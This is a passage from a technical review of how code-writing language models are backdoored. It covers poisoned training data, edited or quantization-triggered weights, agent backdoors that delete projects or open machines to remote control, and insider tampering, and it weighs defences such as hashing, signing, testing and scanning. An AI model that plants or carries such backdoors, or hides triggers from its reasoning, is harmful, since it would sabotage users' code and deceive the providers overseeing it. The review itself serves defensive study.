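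The CodeGen experiments make the poison look harder to filter than it was. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 poisoned files by producing 16 near-copies of each of ten originals, so ordinary removal of near-duplicates could have left about ten files. They point out that an attacker could add random comments to make the copies less alike, and might do better with more originals, but they did not test the attack against deduplication. Like Yan and colleagues, they also tried three settings for the randomness of the model's output and reported the highest success rate, although a real attacker couldn't choose the victim's setting.

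When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the fine-tuning set by adding only clean data, TrojanPuzzle's success rate within ten attempts barely changed, falling from 20.4% to 20.0%. This fits the evidence from other kinds of backdoor that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. The success rate was slightly lower, at 18.5%, in a model with 2.7 billion parameters.

### Attacks on newer models

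*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent attack that hides the trigger instead of the flaw. The trigger is the code layout produced by a particular automatic formatter, a tool that standardises spacing and line breaks. Many projects require contributors to use one, so the victims supply the trigger themselves. This is model poisoning rather than data poisoning, because the attackers fine-tune an open model on their own data, half of it poisoned, and publish the result as a secure coding assistant. A provider that adopts the model can't protect itself by vetting its own data.

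The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and allowed one attempt per prompt. On the attackers' own test prompts, the model wrote code that failed to check its input properly 94.9% of the time with the trigger and 3.2% without it. The 95% headline figure comes from these prompts, which were the most favourable to the attack. With the trigger, the rate fell to 90.9% on real code chosen for its relevance and 46.8% on randomly chosen real code. For SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor alter a database query, the triggered rates in the same three settings were 67.2%, 35.3% and 1.0%.

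Fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts did little to remove the backdoor from a 7-billion-parameter model. The rate of the input-checking flaw stayed at about 98%, and the rate of SQL injection fell from 72% to 60%. However, the 32-billion-parameter models lost an average of 6 percentage points on one standard coding benchmark and nearly 8 on another. A provider could notice this drop by comparing them with the original. Tran and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the static analyser CodeQL flagged the code, so a provider that ran CodeQL on the model's output would have caught every success they counted.

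The attackers also poisoned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On average, its rate of vulnerable code was 62 percentage points higher with the trigger than without it, so a reasoning model can learn such a backdoor. But they trained their models to write only a brief reasoning step before the code, so the result doesn't show whether longer reasoning would expose or correct the flaw.

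In *AKRASIA*, Chua, Nambiar and colleagues (2026) tested newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but their attack involves no training. The attacker either controls a service that rewrites users' prompts or intercepts the prompts on the network, then adds instructions to write harmful code and not mention the reason. This is closer to prompt injection, although the researchers call it a backdoor.

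On code-writing tasks, the models followed the added instructions between 55% (GPT-5.5) and 90% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) of the time. These figures don't measure how easily someone could poison the same models' training data, but they suggest that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show why it wrote a harmful line. This matters if a provider reads that reasoning to vet examples. A provider that trained on users' sessions could collect harmful code with an innocent-looking explanation, though the same record would contain the tampered prompt.

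### Purchased examples and training environments

Providers buy worked examples from vendors, and a dishonest contractor could use the substitution that Cotroneo and colleagues tested, pairing an accurate description with code that works but is unsafe. A provider that checked only whether the code ran and matched its description would find nothing wrong. Unlike an outsider, the contractor wouldn't have to get the example past a crawler or buy stars for a repository.

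Vendors can supply training environments for reinforcement learning, each with a task, the files and tools the model may use, and a grader. The model writes the solutions itself, so a vendor can influence them without supplying any unsafe code. In the page-rendering example, a test that required the visitor's HTML to come back unchanged would fail the safe version and reward the unsafe one. The provider would have to read the test to find the problem.

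*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks the model's answers. The attackers altered only the prompts, not the checking program, so that the model solved the task only when it also produced harmful text. The reward for a correct answer then reinforced the harmful text too. About 200 poisoned prompts were enough, whatever the size of the dataset. The backdoor made the model ignore its safety rules, but it is unclear whether the same method could teach it to write insecure code. A test suite that ignores security would similarly reward insecure code that passes the tests.

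A backdoor from an earlier stage can also exploit clean reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), the attacker has no access to the training tasks, the rewards or the training software. The backdoor makes the model query an outside service. These queries can reveal the provider's private training tasks to the attacker, and the service can return answers designed to influence the model. If those answers help the model solve tasks, training will reward it for using the service. Zhan and colleagues saw almost no change in their backdoor during reinforcement learning, possibly because stealing credentials did not help their model earn a reward.

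The attack works only if the training environment allows outside connections, which *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* describes as routine for coding agents. A provider can block most of these connections, keep local copies of the packages that tasks need, and log any remaining traffic. This would stop both the leak and the outside influence, even if the provider had not found the backdoor.

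### User feedback

Experiments have since given some support to Banerjee and Aarne's idea that outsiders could poison a model through ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how a single user could do this without any special access. Because a model's answers vary, the attacker can keep prompting it until it gives the answer they want, then vote for that answer and against others. Training on the votes then makes the chosen answer more likely for everyone. In the experiments, this taught models false facts and invented financial news, and made them more likely to write insecure code. *FDI* (2024) had already presented an attack on code generators through users' feedback.

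The model writes all the text in this attack, so a filter that looks for outside material will find none. The evidence is in the pattern of votes, such as an account that repeatedly asks about the same coding task or consistently prefers the less secure of two answers. A commercial provider would also mix one person's votes with those of many other users, and could limit how much any account contributes. An attacker would probably need many accounts to noticeably affect a popular model, but might need fewer for a rare task that few others vote on.

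Coding tools can also collect feedback without asking for votes, by recording which suggestions users keep. This signal can favour insecure code even when nobody is attacking, because people keep code that works. In a small lab study by Yan and colleagues, nine of ten programmers accepted at least one disguised flaw. A provider can reduce this problem by running security checks on accepted code before training on it.

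### Text written by another model

A compromised model that writes training examples (the teacher) can put visible flaws in them, or pass on behaviour through examples that contain no sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called the second effect subliminal learning.

In their simplest experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student began as a copy of the teacher without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% afterwards. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, even after another model had removed anything that referred to the animal.

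In a more worrying experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This teacher also produced only numbers, and the researchers removed those with negative associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for a student trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers.

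The explanation is mathematical, and doesn't require a secret code that a person could read. Suppose the student starts with weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's weights are the same except for a small change $\Delta$ that gave it the new behaviour. The student's training then moves it by some amount $\delta$ towards giving the teacher's outputs. Cloud and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently small step,

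$$\delta \cdot \Delta \geq 0,$$

which means that the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the examples are about, and usually moves partly towards it. The proof depends on the two models having the same starting weights. In the experiments, the effect generally disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

That limit doesn't exclude a common case, in which a provider uses one version of a model to write examples for another version with the same base. If someone had compromised the first version, filtering its examples by content might not protect the second. A second model with a different base would avoid this route, though it could still learn from visible flaws in the examples. In the experiments, models passed on preferences and a general tendency to give harmful answers. The experiments don't show that a precise backdoor, such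 as a flaw that appears only in one company's code, would pass between models in the same way.

Provenance records for model-generated fine-tuning examples should include the exact checkpoint that generated each example and the base model that checkpoint came from. If a provider later discovers that a teacher model was compromised, it can then use these records to find the affected student models.

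### What a provider can check

Before fine-tuning, a provider can remove near-duplicates, run several static analysers, and scan comments as though they were code. The analysers and comment scans would catch the undisguised poison of Schuster and colleagues and much of the poison hidden in comments, but not the incomplete code in TrojanPuzzle or the disguised code in CodeBreaker. Yan and colleagues point out that removing all comments would defeat both attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues. It would also remove explanations that help a model connect code to what people ask for.

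A language model can review the examples that remain. The reviewers that CodeBreaker fooled date from 2024, and current ones may do better, but an attacker can use the current ones too. The disguises themselves can be a clue. GPT-4 objected to three of the 30 disguised flaws because of the techniques that hid them. It also flagged all 20 harmless examples of one technique and 13 of 20 harmless examples of another. These false alarms would annoy a programmer, but a provider can usually drop a few harmless examples from a training set without much loss.

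People can't read the whole dataset, but they can concentrate on code where a mistake would matter. Aghakhani and colleagues found that roughly 2,500 of about 246,000 Python files, or about 1%, involved one of their four targets. A real list of sensitive operations would be much longer, and a search for known functions would miss poison with the key words removed. Still, such a search would let a provider review the riskiest examples carefully and add security tests for them, such as the one that submits HTML as a name.

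Looking for unusual activity inside the model has been less successful. Schuster and colleagues tested two methods that try to separate poisoned examples from clean ones by how the model represents them. Even with samples of the attacker's own poison, the methods wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of clean examples, and in some cases they still missed more than half of the poison.

A provider can also try to weaken a backdoor by fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that clean data rarely activates and then fine-tunes the model on clean data. Of the defences Rubel and colleagues tried, they found that only fine-pruning offered much protection. In tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, it cut TrojanPuzzle's success rate on path traversal within ten attempts from 55% to 25%. But three rounds of fine-tuning had no effect on the attack when ten of the 10,000 supposedly clean files were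 poisoned, so the method depends on the provider already having some data it can trust. Separately, a provider can scan the finished model, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) uses CodeBreaker's data to test one such scanner.

### How realistic the attacker's access is

The CodeGen experiments assume that a provider fine-tunes on files from public repositories. CodeGen's own developers did this in 2021, and a company adapting an open model to a programming language might do the same today. A large provider's post-training data is mostly private, so for an outsider, attacks through public repositories are now more relevant to pretraining. The poison would then also have to survive post-training. The experiments did not test this, because they measured the models straight after fine-tuning.

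*Beware EviLLM* (2026) proposes an attack through a user's compromised browser or account. It argues that poisoning is a poor choice for an attacker because data cleaning can easily defeat it and the planted behaviour is fixed once training ends. TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker show that this overstates how easily data cleaning defeats poisoning. The fixed behaviour is a disadvantage, though, since a change to a web framework could make a planted flaw useless. Rubel and colleagues describe a variant in which text in the victim's repository selects the flaw when the model is used, but the attacker needs permission to edit that repository.

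A contractor or an employee of a data vendor is better placed than an outsider to poison fine-tuning data. They know what kind of example the provider wants, can submit many over several months, and may learn from rejected work what the provider's checks detect. None of these experiments tested a real vendor's review process, so they can't show how often such an attempt would succeed. A provider could find out by asking a trusted contractor to submit working but insecure examples and counting how many get through, then removing those examples before training.

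## Guarding the weights: altered checkpoints, insiders and the serving system

Vetting training data does not stop a publisher of open weights, an employee or an intruder from planting a backdoor by changing the weights directly. These attackers need more access than someone who posts poisoned text through a comment form, but Schuster and colleagues found that they can aim more precisely. Tampering with weights is also easier for the provider to check for, because it can compare a weights file with an earlier copy, while nobody has a clean copy of the web to compare training data with.

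### Adopting another organisation's weights

Some well-known coding products are built on other companies' open models. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and acknowledged this in March 2026 after users noticed. Cognition said in 2025 that it had trained its SWE-1.5 model on top of an open-source model, which it did not name. People who run open agent programs such as OpenClaw often choose the weights themselves. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the file these users download is often a version that a third party has compressed, fine-tuned or merged with another model.

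In *Kerkoporta* (2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues from Northeastern University and Microsoft tested what a hostile publisher could do with such a version. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models (4 and 9 billion parameters) on records of a coding agent at work. In the poisoned records, the agent read something containing a trigger and then took one of three harmful actions: deleting the user's project, leaking every command run on the machine, or opening the machine to remote control. The researchers ran the models in the agent programs Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source Pi.

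The main tests used Claude Code and five popular GitHub repositories that were not among the training tasks. The attack never worked on them at poison rates of 10% or less. At 25%, it succeeded in 33% to 63% of the sessions in which the agent encountered the trigger, depending on the model and the payload. At 50%, it succeeded in 84% to 95% of them. The headline figure of 96.2% is for the smaller model at the 50% rate, after some further training. Syros and colleagues calculated the poison rate as a percentage of the clean data alone, so 50% means about 1,200 poisoned records added to 2,400 clean ones. An outsider could hardly slip that much into a provider's fine-tuning data, but a publisher that controls the training can add as much as it wants.

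Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, so the researchers added a short stage of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. The table shows average scores on two coding-agent benchmarks, including runs that exceeded the time limit.

| Model and benchmark | Original model | After planting | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 24.1 | 35.6 |
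| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 38.1 | 40.9 |
| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.4 | 47.3 |

The further training barely affected the backdoor. Syros and colleagues conclude that a compromised model can outperform the clean one, which gives people a reason to adopt it. On TerminalBench-Lite, the smaller compromised model did outperform the original, but the larger one did so only if the runs that timed out are excluded. The original models also didn't get the extra reinforcement learning, and might have gained just as much from it. A user choosing between free downloads wouldn't know that. But a provider that ran both benchmarks on the larger model would have seen its score fall 7 points on SWE-bench Verified.

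Reading the models' reasoning would also have exposed this attack, because they wrote there that they had noticed a trigger. When the researchers removed those remarks from the poisoned records, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero in the larger. But a provider shouldn't rely on the reasoning to reveal an attack, because Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked entirely benign.

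The backdoor also worked in agent programs it had not been trained for, with average success rates of 74% to 77% in Pi and 37% to 63% in Codex. The researchers then made a version that needed both the trigger and one particular Claude Code tool. When the tool was available, this version succeeded in 62.8% of sessions with the smaller model and 95.0% with the larger. It never succeeded without the tool or in Pi. Testers often use a simplified agent program because it is cheaper to run, and Syros and colleagues removed most of Claude Code's roughly 40 tools for their own tests. A provider that did the same could remove the tool the backdoor needs and so miss the backdoor in testing.

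Cruder changes take much less work. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear altered an open model in about an hour for less than $100. According to *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026), Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when told to stop. Ten training examples were then enough to make it regularly write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands remotely. The flaw also appeared in code on unfamiliar subjects. Paxton-Fear found larger models easier to alter, as Bowen and colleagues did in most of the model series they tested.

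Antipov gives neither the model's name nor a success rate, so this result is hard to compare with the others. A flaw that appears in so many kinds of code should also be easier to find than one with a narrow trigger. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes a more selective attack. AISLE altered five open models to add a potentially malicious payload only to changes to the Linux kernel. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU. The payload appeared in every kernel change and in none of the other tasks tested, so a provider could have found it only by testing kernel work.

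Running a model on one's own machines doesn't help against any of these attacks. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, observes that many Western companies run Chinese open models locally to keep their data from going abroad. This protects them from the company that would otherwise host the model, but the weights are the same wherever they run. Kaplan built a model that demonstrates the problem. According to Antipov, when it works on drug development, it secretly sends the data out through the user's own email tool.

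A provider can at least rule out tampering by third parties by downloading weights only from the original publisher and checking the files against the publisher's hashes. The hashes are ideally obtained from somewhere other than the download site, because an intruder who could replace a file there might also be able to replace the hash displayed beside it. Zeng and colleagues mention that in July 2026, during an internal security evaluation, OpenAI's agents compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts model weights.

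If the original publisher planted the backdoor, there is no clean copy to compare with. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect such a backdoor, and calls for independent auditors to have access to the publisher's data and training. It also says there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that this is an integrity problem whose remedies are a documented lineage, reproducible training and evidence of tampering.

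The two disagree less than the title of the reply suggests, since both call for better records of where models come from. Evidence of tampering works well against altered copies, but it can't reveal what a hostile publisher did before the first release. Reproducible training would help with that, but it is rarely possible for large models. For now, a provider that adopts open weights relies mostly on its own tests and the publisher's honesty.

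### Editing the weights directly

An attacker with a copy of a model can also change specific weights without retraining the whole model. In 2023, Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. The company edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the Moon, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. Zeng and colleagues note that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

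PoisonGPT changed one fact. Zeng and colleagues' own attack, Lazarus, makes an agent run a command. It uses the neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, whose output is

$$\sum_{n} a_n(h)\, w_n,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state at that point in the text, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is a fixed set of numbers that makes some next tokens more likely and others less. Many neurons are dormant, which means that $a_n(h)$ stays near zero on ordinary text and removing them makes little difference. Lazarus rewrites a few of them so that they respond only after the trigger, each pushing the model towards one token of the payload. A payload of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

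The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that works in a command line. They fitted the edits using only 23 example sessions. The model then produced the payload in 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none without it. The same approach worked in 51.0% of triggered sessions with the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, and in 83.7% when they used about 2,400 examples. Zeng and colleagues call this larger model "equally vulnerable", which overstates the result, but success in half of triggered sessions would still be enough for an attacker.

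The method suits short, fixed payloads. It could not easily teach a model to leave out a permission check in whatever code it writes. But a short command is enough to download and run a longer program, so the damage depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do.

Attackers may not need much expertise either. Claude Code found the central idea of Lazarus on its own in February 2026, after one of the researchers asked it to look for ways to plant a backdoor without training. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose DeepSeek model a written description of a backdoor and tools for inspecting and editing weights. The model chose where and how to edit, with no training and no suggested method. Over 18 sessions, the backdoors worked on an average of 99.2% of triggered tests, and each session took about 17 minutes and cost $1.74.

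Those targets were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the payload only made them label a positive review as negative. Writing a working exploit would be harder. The attacker also needs write access to the weights file. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), which tested similar edits, does not assume that anyone could get it through a model's public interface. As editing gets easier, a provider's protection depends more on controlling who can write to its weights.

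If a file should not have changed, comparing hashes reveals an edit to even one number. Comparison is harder when the provider expects differences, such as those between a base model and a fine-tuned version. Zeng and colleagues recommend looking at the pattern of changes, because fine-tuning and compression usually change many weights a little, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. An attacker could avoid that pattern. In 17 of Liu and colleagues' 18 sessions, the editing model spread its change across a whole matrix of weights, and the overall size of the weights shifted by less than 1%. Without a trusted original, the provider has to search the weights for signs of a backdoor, which is less reliable than a comparison.

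### Models that turn harmful when compressed

A publisher can also release weights that are harmless until somebody compresses them. The simplest form of compression rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s).$$

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. When weights are rounded to multiples of $s$, every weight between $s(k-\tfrac12)$ and $s(k+\tfrac12)$ becomes $sk$, so many different models compress to the same one. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Kazuki Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich used this to make a model that seems harmless until it is quantized. They trained a model to behave harmfully, worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and then trained the harmful behaviour away while keeping every weight within those limits. The full-precision model passed its tests,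 but quantizing it restored the harmful behaviour.

Writing insecure code was one of the behaviours they planted. In 2025 they extended the attack to GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. GGUF's compression methods are more complicated than plain rounding. The compressed models wrote insecure code far more often than the originals, by as much as 88.7 percentage points.

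The attacker in this case only has to publish the original weights, and the provider then activates the harmful behaviour by compressing them. The downloaded file has valid hashes and signatures, and the compression software works as intended. A provider can detect the attack by running its security tests on the exact file it will serve. Other researchers have built models that turn harmful only after a user fine-tunes them, so it's worth repeating the tests after every step that changes the weights.

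Repeating the tests also helps if someone has altered the compression software. Compression, unlike training, can usually be repeated exactly, so two engineers can also check for this by compressing the same checkpoint on separate machines, with separately obtained copies of the software, and comparing the hashes.

### Templates, loading code and memory

A model's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same. A small program called a chat template combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of tools into the single stream of text that a chat model receives. Publishers distribute the template with the weights. Anyone who can edit the template can insert an instruction, hidden from the user, into every conversation or only into those that mention a particular company. Checking a hash of the weights alone will not detect the change.

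To alter a model's chat template, an attacker needs write access to the model's public repository or to the provider's serving configuration. This is one of the easier changes to find, because a template is short and readable. A provider can add the template to the files it hashes and signs, and log the full text that reaches the model in a sample of test conversations.

The software that loads the weights is a more conventional risk. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* separates the dangers of untrusted hosting, untrusted code and file formats, and the weights themselves. Some older weight formats can run a program when someone opens the file, and some models need custom code from the publisher to load. Such code runs on the provider's server and could change the weights in memory after the hash check has passed. Formats that store only numbers remove the danger from opening the file,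 but the provider still has to review any custom code or refuse to run it.

Weights can also change in memory without any software writing to them. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that electrical interference flips bits in neighbouring rows. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer on an Nvidia graphics card to flip a single bit, which cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from about 80% to below 1%. An attacker would have to run a program on the same card as the provider's model, which is possible when customers of a cloud service share hardware.

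Flipping bits in the memory that holds a model's weights can ruin the model, but customers would soon notice. Planting a useful backdoor would take several flips at specific places, and the attacker doesn't control which bits are vulnerable. This is probably the least practical attack here for anyone who wants to change the code a model writes. The flips don't alter the file on disk, so checking its hash again won't detect them. Error-correcting memory repairs most single-bit errors, and a provider can also avoid sharing GPUs with other cloud customers and reload the weights regularly.

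### Insiders and stolen credentials

For a provider that trains its own models, Zeng and colleagues think the main danger is an employee who can write to the weights before release. ByteDance's intern reportedly disrupted training with ordinary access, and the LiteLLM attackers stole cloud credentials that might have given an outsider similar access. Such an attacker doesn't need a large cluster, because Lazarus requires only the ability to run the model and a few hundred small training steps on the edited neurons.

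Editing the weights directly requires a copy of them, since the edits have to fit the particular model. For a private model, the attacker must therefore read the weights before altering them, so defences against theft, such as limits on how much data can leave the provider's network, also make this kind of tampering harder. These defences don't stop an insider who does all the work on the provider's own machines, or one who changes the training code and lets the normal run produce the compromised checkpoint.

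An insider can also change the serving system without touching the weights. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had modified the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, bypassing the company's review of prompt changes. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange. An instruction for a code model to prefer a slightly weaker encryption setting for certain customers could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

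Separating permissions limits what any one person can do. A training job needs to save new checkpoints but doesn't need to overwrite old ones, and some storage systems can block overwriting for a set period. A separate system can hash each checkpoint as soon as the job saves it, so that an engineer who later alters the file can't also change the recorded hash to match. People who choose which file to serve don't need permission to edit it.

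Approval by more than one person is the usual defence against a single dishonest employee or stolen password. The second person can read a change to ordinary software, but nobody can read a change to billions of weights. An approver who sees only a file name and a hash confirms little more than that the release was expected. The approver needs something to check, such as a record linking the file to a known training run and test results for that exact hash. Two coding agents that run on the same model shouldn't count as two approvers.

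A provider can also check a training run later by restarting it from a saved checkpoint and comparing the result with the next saved checkpoint. Small numerical differences between machines would prevent an exact match, but if someone had swapped the checkpoint or heavily edited a few neurons in between, the discrepancy would be much larger. Rerunning a few randomly chosen stretches would take far less computation than repeating the whole run. This check would not reveal poisoned data, because the rerun would use the same poisoned data.

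### What a valid signature shows

The provider hashes every file in a release, lists the hashes, and adds a digital signature to the list using a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that list and that the files still match it.

A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the training was clean or that the signer knew what was in the file. If an intruder edits a clean model after the release team signs it, the signature check will fail. If an outsider plants poisoned code, the provider trains on it, and the release team signs the finished model, every later check will succeed and customers will receive the poisoned model.

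Signed build records cover more of the model's history. The training system records the hashes of the data, the code and any base model it used, and signs that record along with the resulting model. A provider can use these records to trace the effects of a poisoned input. However, they are only as reliable as the system that writes them, and they don't show whether a dataset was poisoned.

| Check | What it establishes | What it misses |
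|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the copy that someone hashed | Earlier changes; an intruder who replaces the hash too |
| Signature | The key's holder signed these exact files | Anything planted before signing; a stolen key |
| Signed build record | Which data, code and base model the training system recorded | Poison in those inputs; a compromised training system |
| Approval by several people | More than one person accepted the release | Flaws the approvers can't see; administrators who can bypass approval |
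| Test of the served model | The live system matches a trusted copy on the tested prompts | Behaviour that those prompts don't trigger |

When a provider signs and checks its weights matters as much as which check it uses. If it signs only the final compressed file, any change made between the end of training and signing will appear legitimate. Signing each checkpoint when the training job saves it, and checking the signature before every later step, leaves much less time for an unnoticed change.

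### Checking the model that customers receive

A file can pass all these checks without being the one that serves customers. An attacker might redirect some requests to another server, or a deployment engineer might load the wrong version by mistake. In August 2025, Anthropic mistakenly sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a version that handles longer inputs. The error affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, and the company fixed the routing about a month later. Anthropic said its evaluations had not detected the decline that users were reporting. An attacker who redirected only one customer's requests would leave far less evidence.

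Outsiders can use statistics to test whether a model has been substituted. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin sent the same prompts to commercial services and to trusted copies of Meta's open Llama models, then compared the distributions of answers. For 11 of the 31 services, the distribution differed from that of Meta's original weights. Customers therefore can't assume that a service is running a model exactly as its publisher released it, although compression or different settings could explain the differences, and the test doesn't show that anyone acted maliciously.

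For a closed model, customers have no reference copy, so the provider has to run the comparison. It can keep a trusted copy on an isolated machine, send the same prompts to that copy and the live system, and compare the probabilities each gives to every possible next token. This is more sensitive than comparing finished answers. Even on ordinary text, Lazarus shifted these probabilities slightly in the models for which Zeng and colleagues report the figures. A provider might detect the shift if it is larger than the normal variation between chips. The test prompts should reach the live system through the same route as customers' requests, because an attacker who could recognise the test prompts could send them to a clean model.

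Some server hardware supports a more direct check, called remote attestation. The processor measures the software as it starts and signs a report of the measurements. If that software also hashes the weights before loading them, the provider's security team can confirm that a server in a rented data centre is running the approved file. Attestation covers system prompts and templates only if the provider includes them in the measurements. It also won't detect a backdoor that was already in the approved file.

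The backdoor in one *Kerkoporta* model needed a particular tool, which is a reason to test the whole product as well as the weights. Such tests use the agent program, tools and system prompt that customers will have, and need repeating when any of them changes. An update that adds a tool could activate a backdoor that had been in the weights for months.

### What providers and official bodies publish

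Public guidance on protecting weights has focused on theft. The influential RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security, based on the kinds of attacker each could stop from stealing a model. When Anthropic announced stronger protections in May 2025, it said they were meant to make its weights harder to steal. Some of the measures, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, would also hinder tampering. But a provider could score well on protection against theft and still let one engineer overwrite a checkpoint.

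Government guidance covers integrity, though mostly in general terms. In *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from five countries advise organisations to verify the origin and integrity of models with signatures and checksums. They also recommend keeping hashes and encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof location, which would help an organisation detect altered files and restore clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) goes further in principle, saying that language models need integrity protection from development to deployment.

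Signing has made the most practical progress. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models, and Nvidia has signed the models in its catalogue since March 2025. Zeng and colleagues want sites that host models to also show, before people download a model, where it came from and whether anyone has audited it. They warn that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

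These measures mainly help people who download weights. Someone who uses a closed code model through a subscription never receives the file, so they have no signature to check. They could ask who can replace the model in production, whether the provider tests the compressed version, and how it confirms which version is running. The large providers publish much less about these controls than about preventing theft.

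## Testing a model for planted behaviour before release

Hashes and signatures can confirm that customers receive the model a provider approved, but the provider still has to find out whether that model contains a backdoor. Most tests for backdoors require some knowledge of the attack, such as the kind of flaw the attacker wants, who would benefit or what the trigger looks like. A provider usually knows none of this before release.

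### Why benchmarks miss backdoors

A capability benchmark counts how many of a fixed set of tasks a model completes. A trigger that occurs in one task in 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of appearing among the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and a secret passphrase would have almost none. Even if the trigger did appear, the model would lose a point only if the payload broke the program. Code that renders a web page unsafely would still pass, and a single extra failure would look like chance.

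*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a random sample of applications, but this will miss wrong decisions on rare inputs. A good benchmark score is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor. A fall in the score, like the one in the larger *Kerkoporta* model, is a reason to investigate, though it can have many innocent causes.

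### Searching for a fixed payload

A tester who knows nothing about the attack can't try every possible trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that instead searches for the payload, the output the trigger is meant to produce. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. When poisoned examples teach it to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, it also learns to follow each token of that sentence with the next. If a tester supplies the sentence's first token after an ordinary prompt, the poisoned model tends to complete the sentence without the trigger.

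Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability that the model predicts the payload's $t$-th token when it has the earlier ones, with or without the trigger. Then

$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $m$ is the payload's length in tokens and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model gives the correct answer an average probability of $\alpha$ on poisoned training examples and $\beta$ on clean ones. The last term in the denominator is small because it spreads the clean data's influence over the whole vocabulary. For a ten-token payload with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the bound never falls below about 0.78.

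The same formula gives only about 0.4 to 0.5 at a poison rate of 0.00016%, the lowest rate in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. The bound is therefore most useful for poisoned fine-tuning, which Shen and colleagues mainly studied. The bound also assumes that the payload never occurs in the clean data.

The scan works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and add it to the end of each of 20 ordinary prompts.
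2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token clearly leads, add it to the sequence. If several are close, look one step further ahead and keep the one that makes the following token most predictable. If the probabilities are spread thinly over many tokens, give up on this starting token.
4. Continue to the end of the sequence, then average the probabilities of its tokens to get a score.
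5. Repeat for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9.

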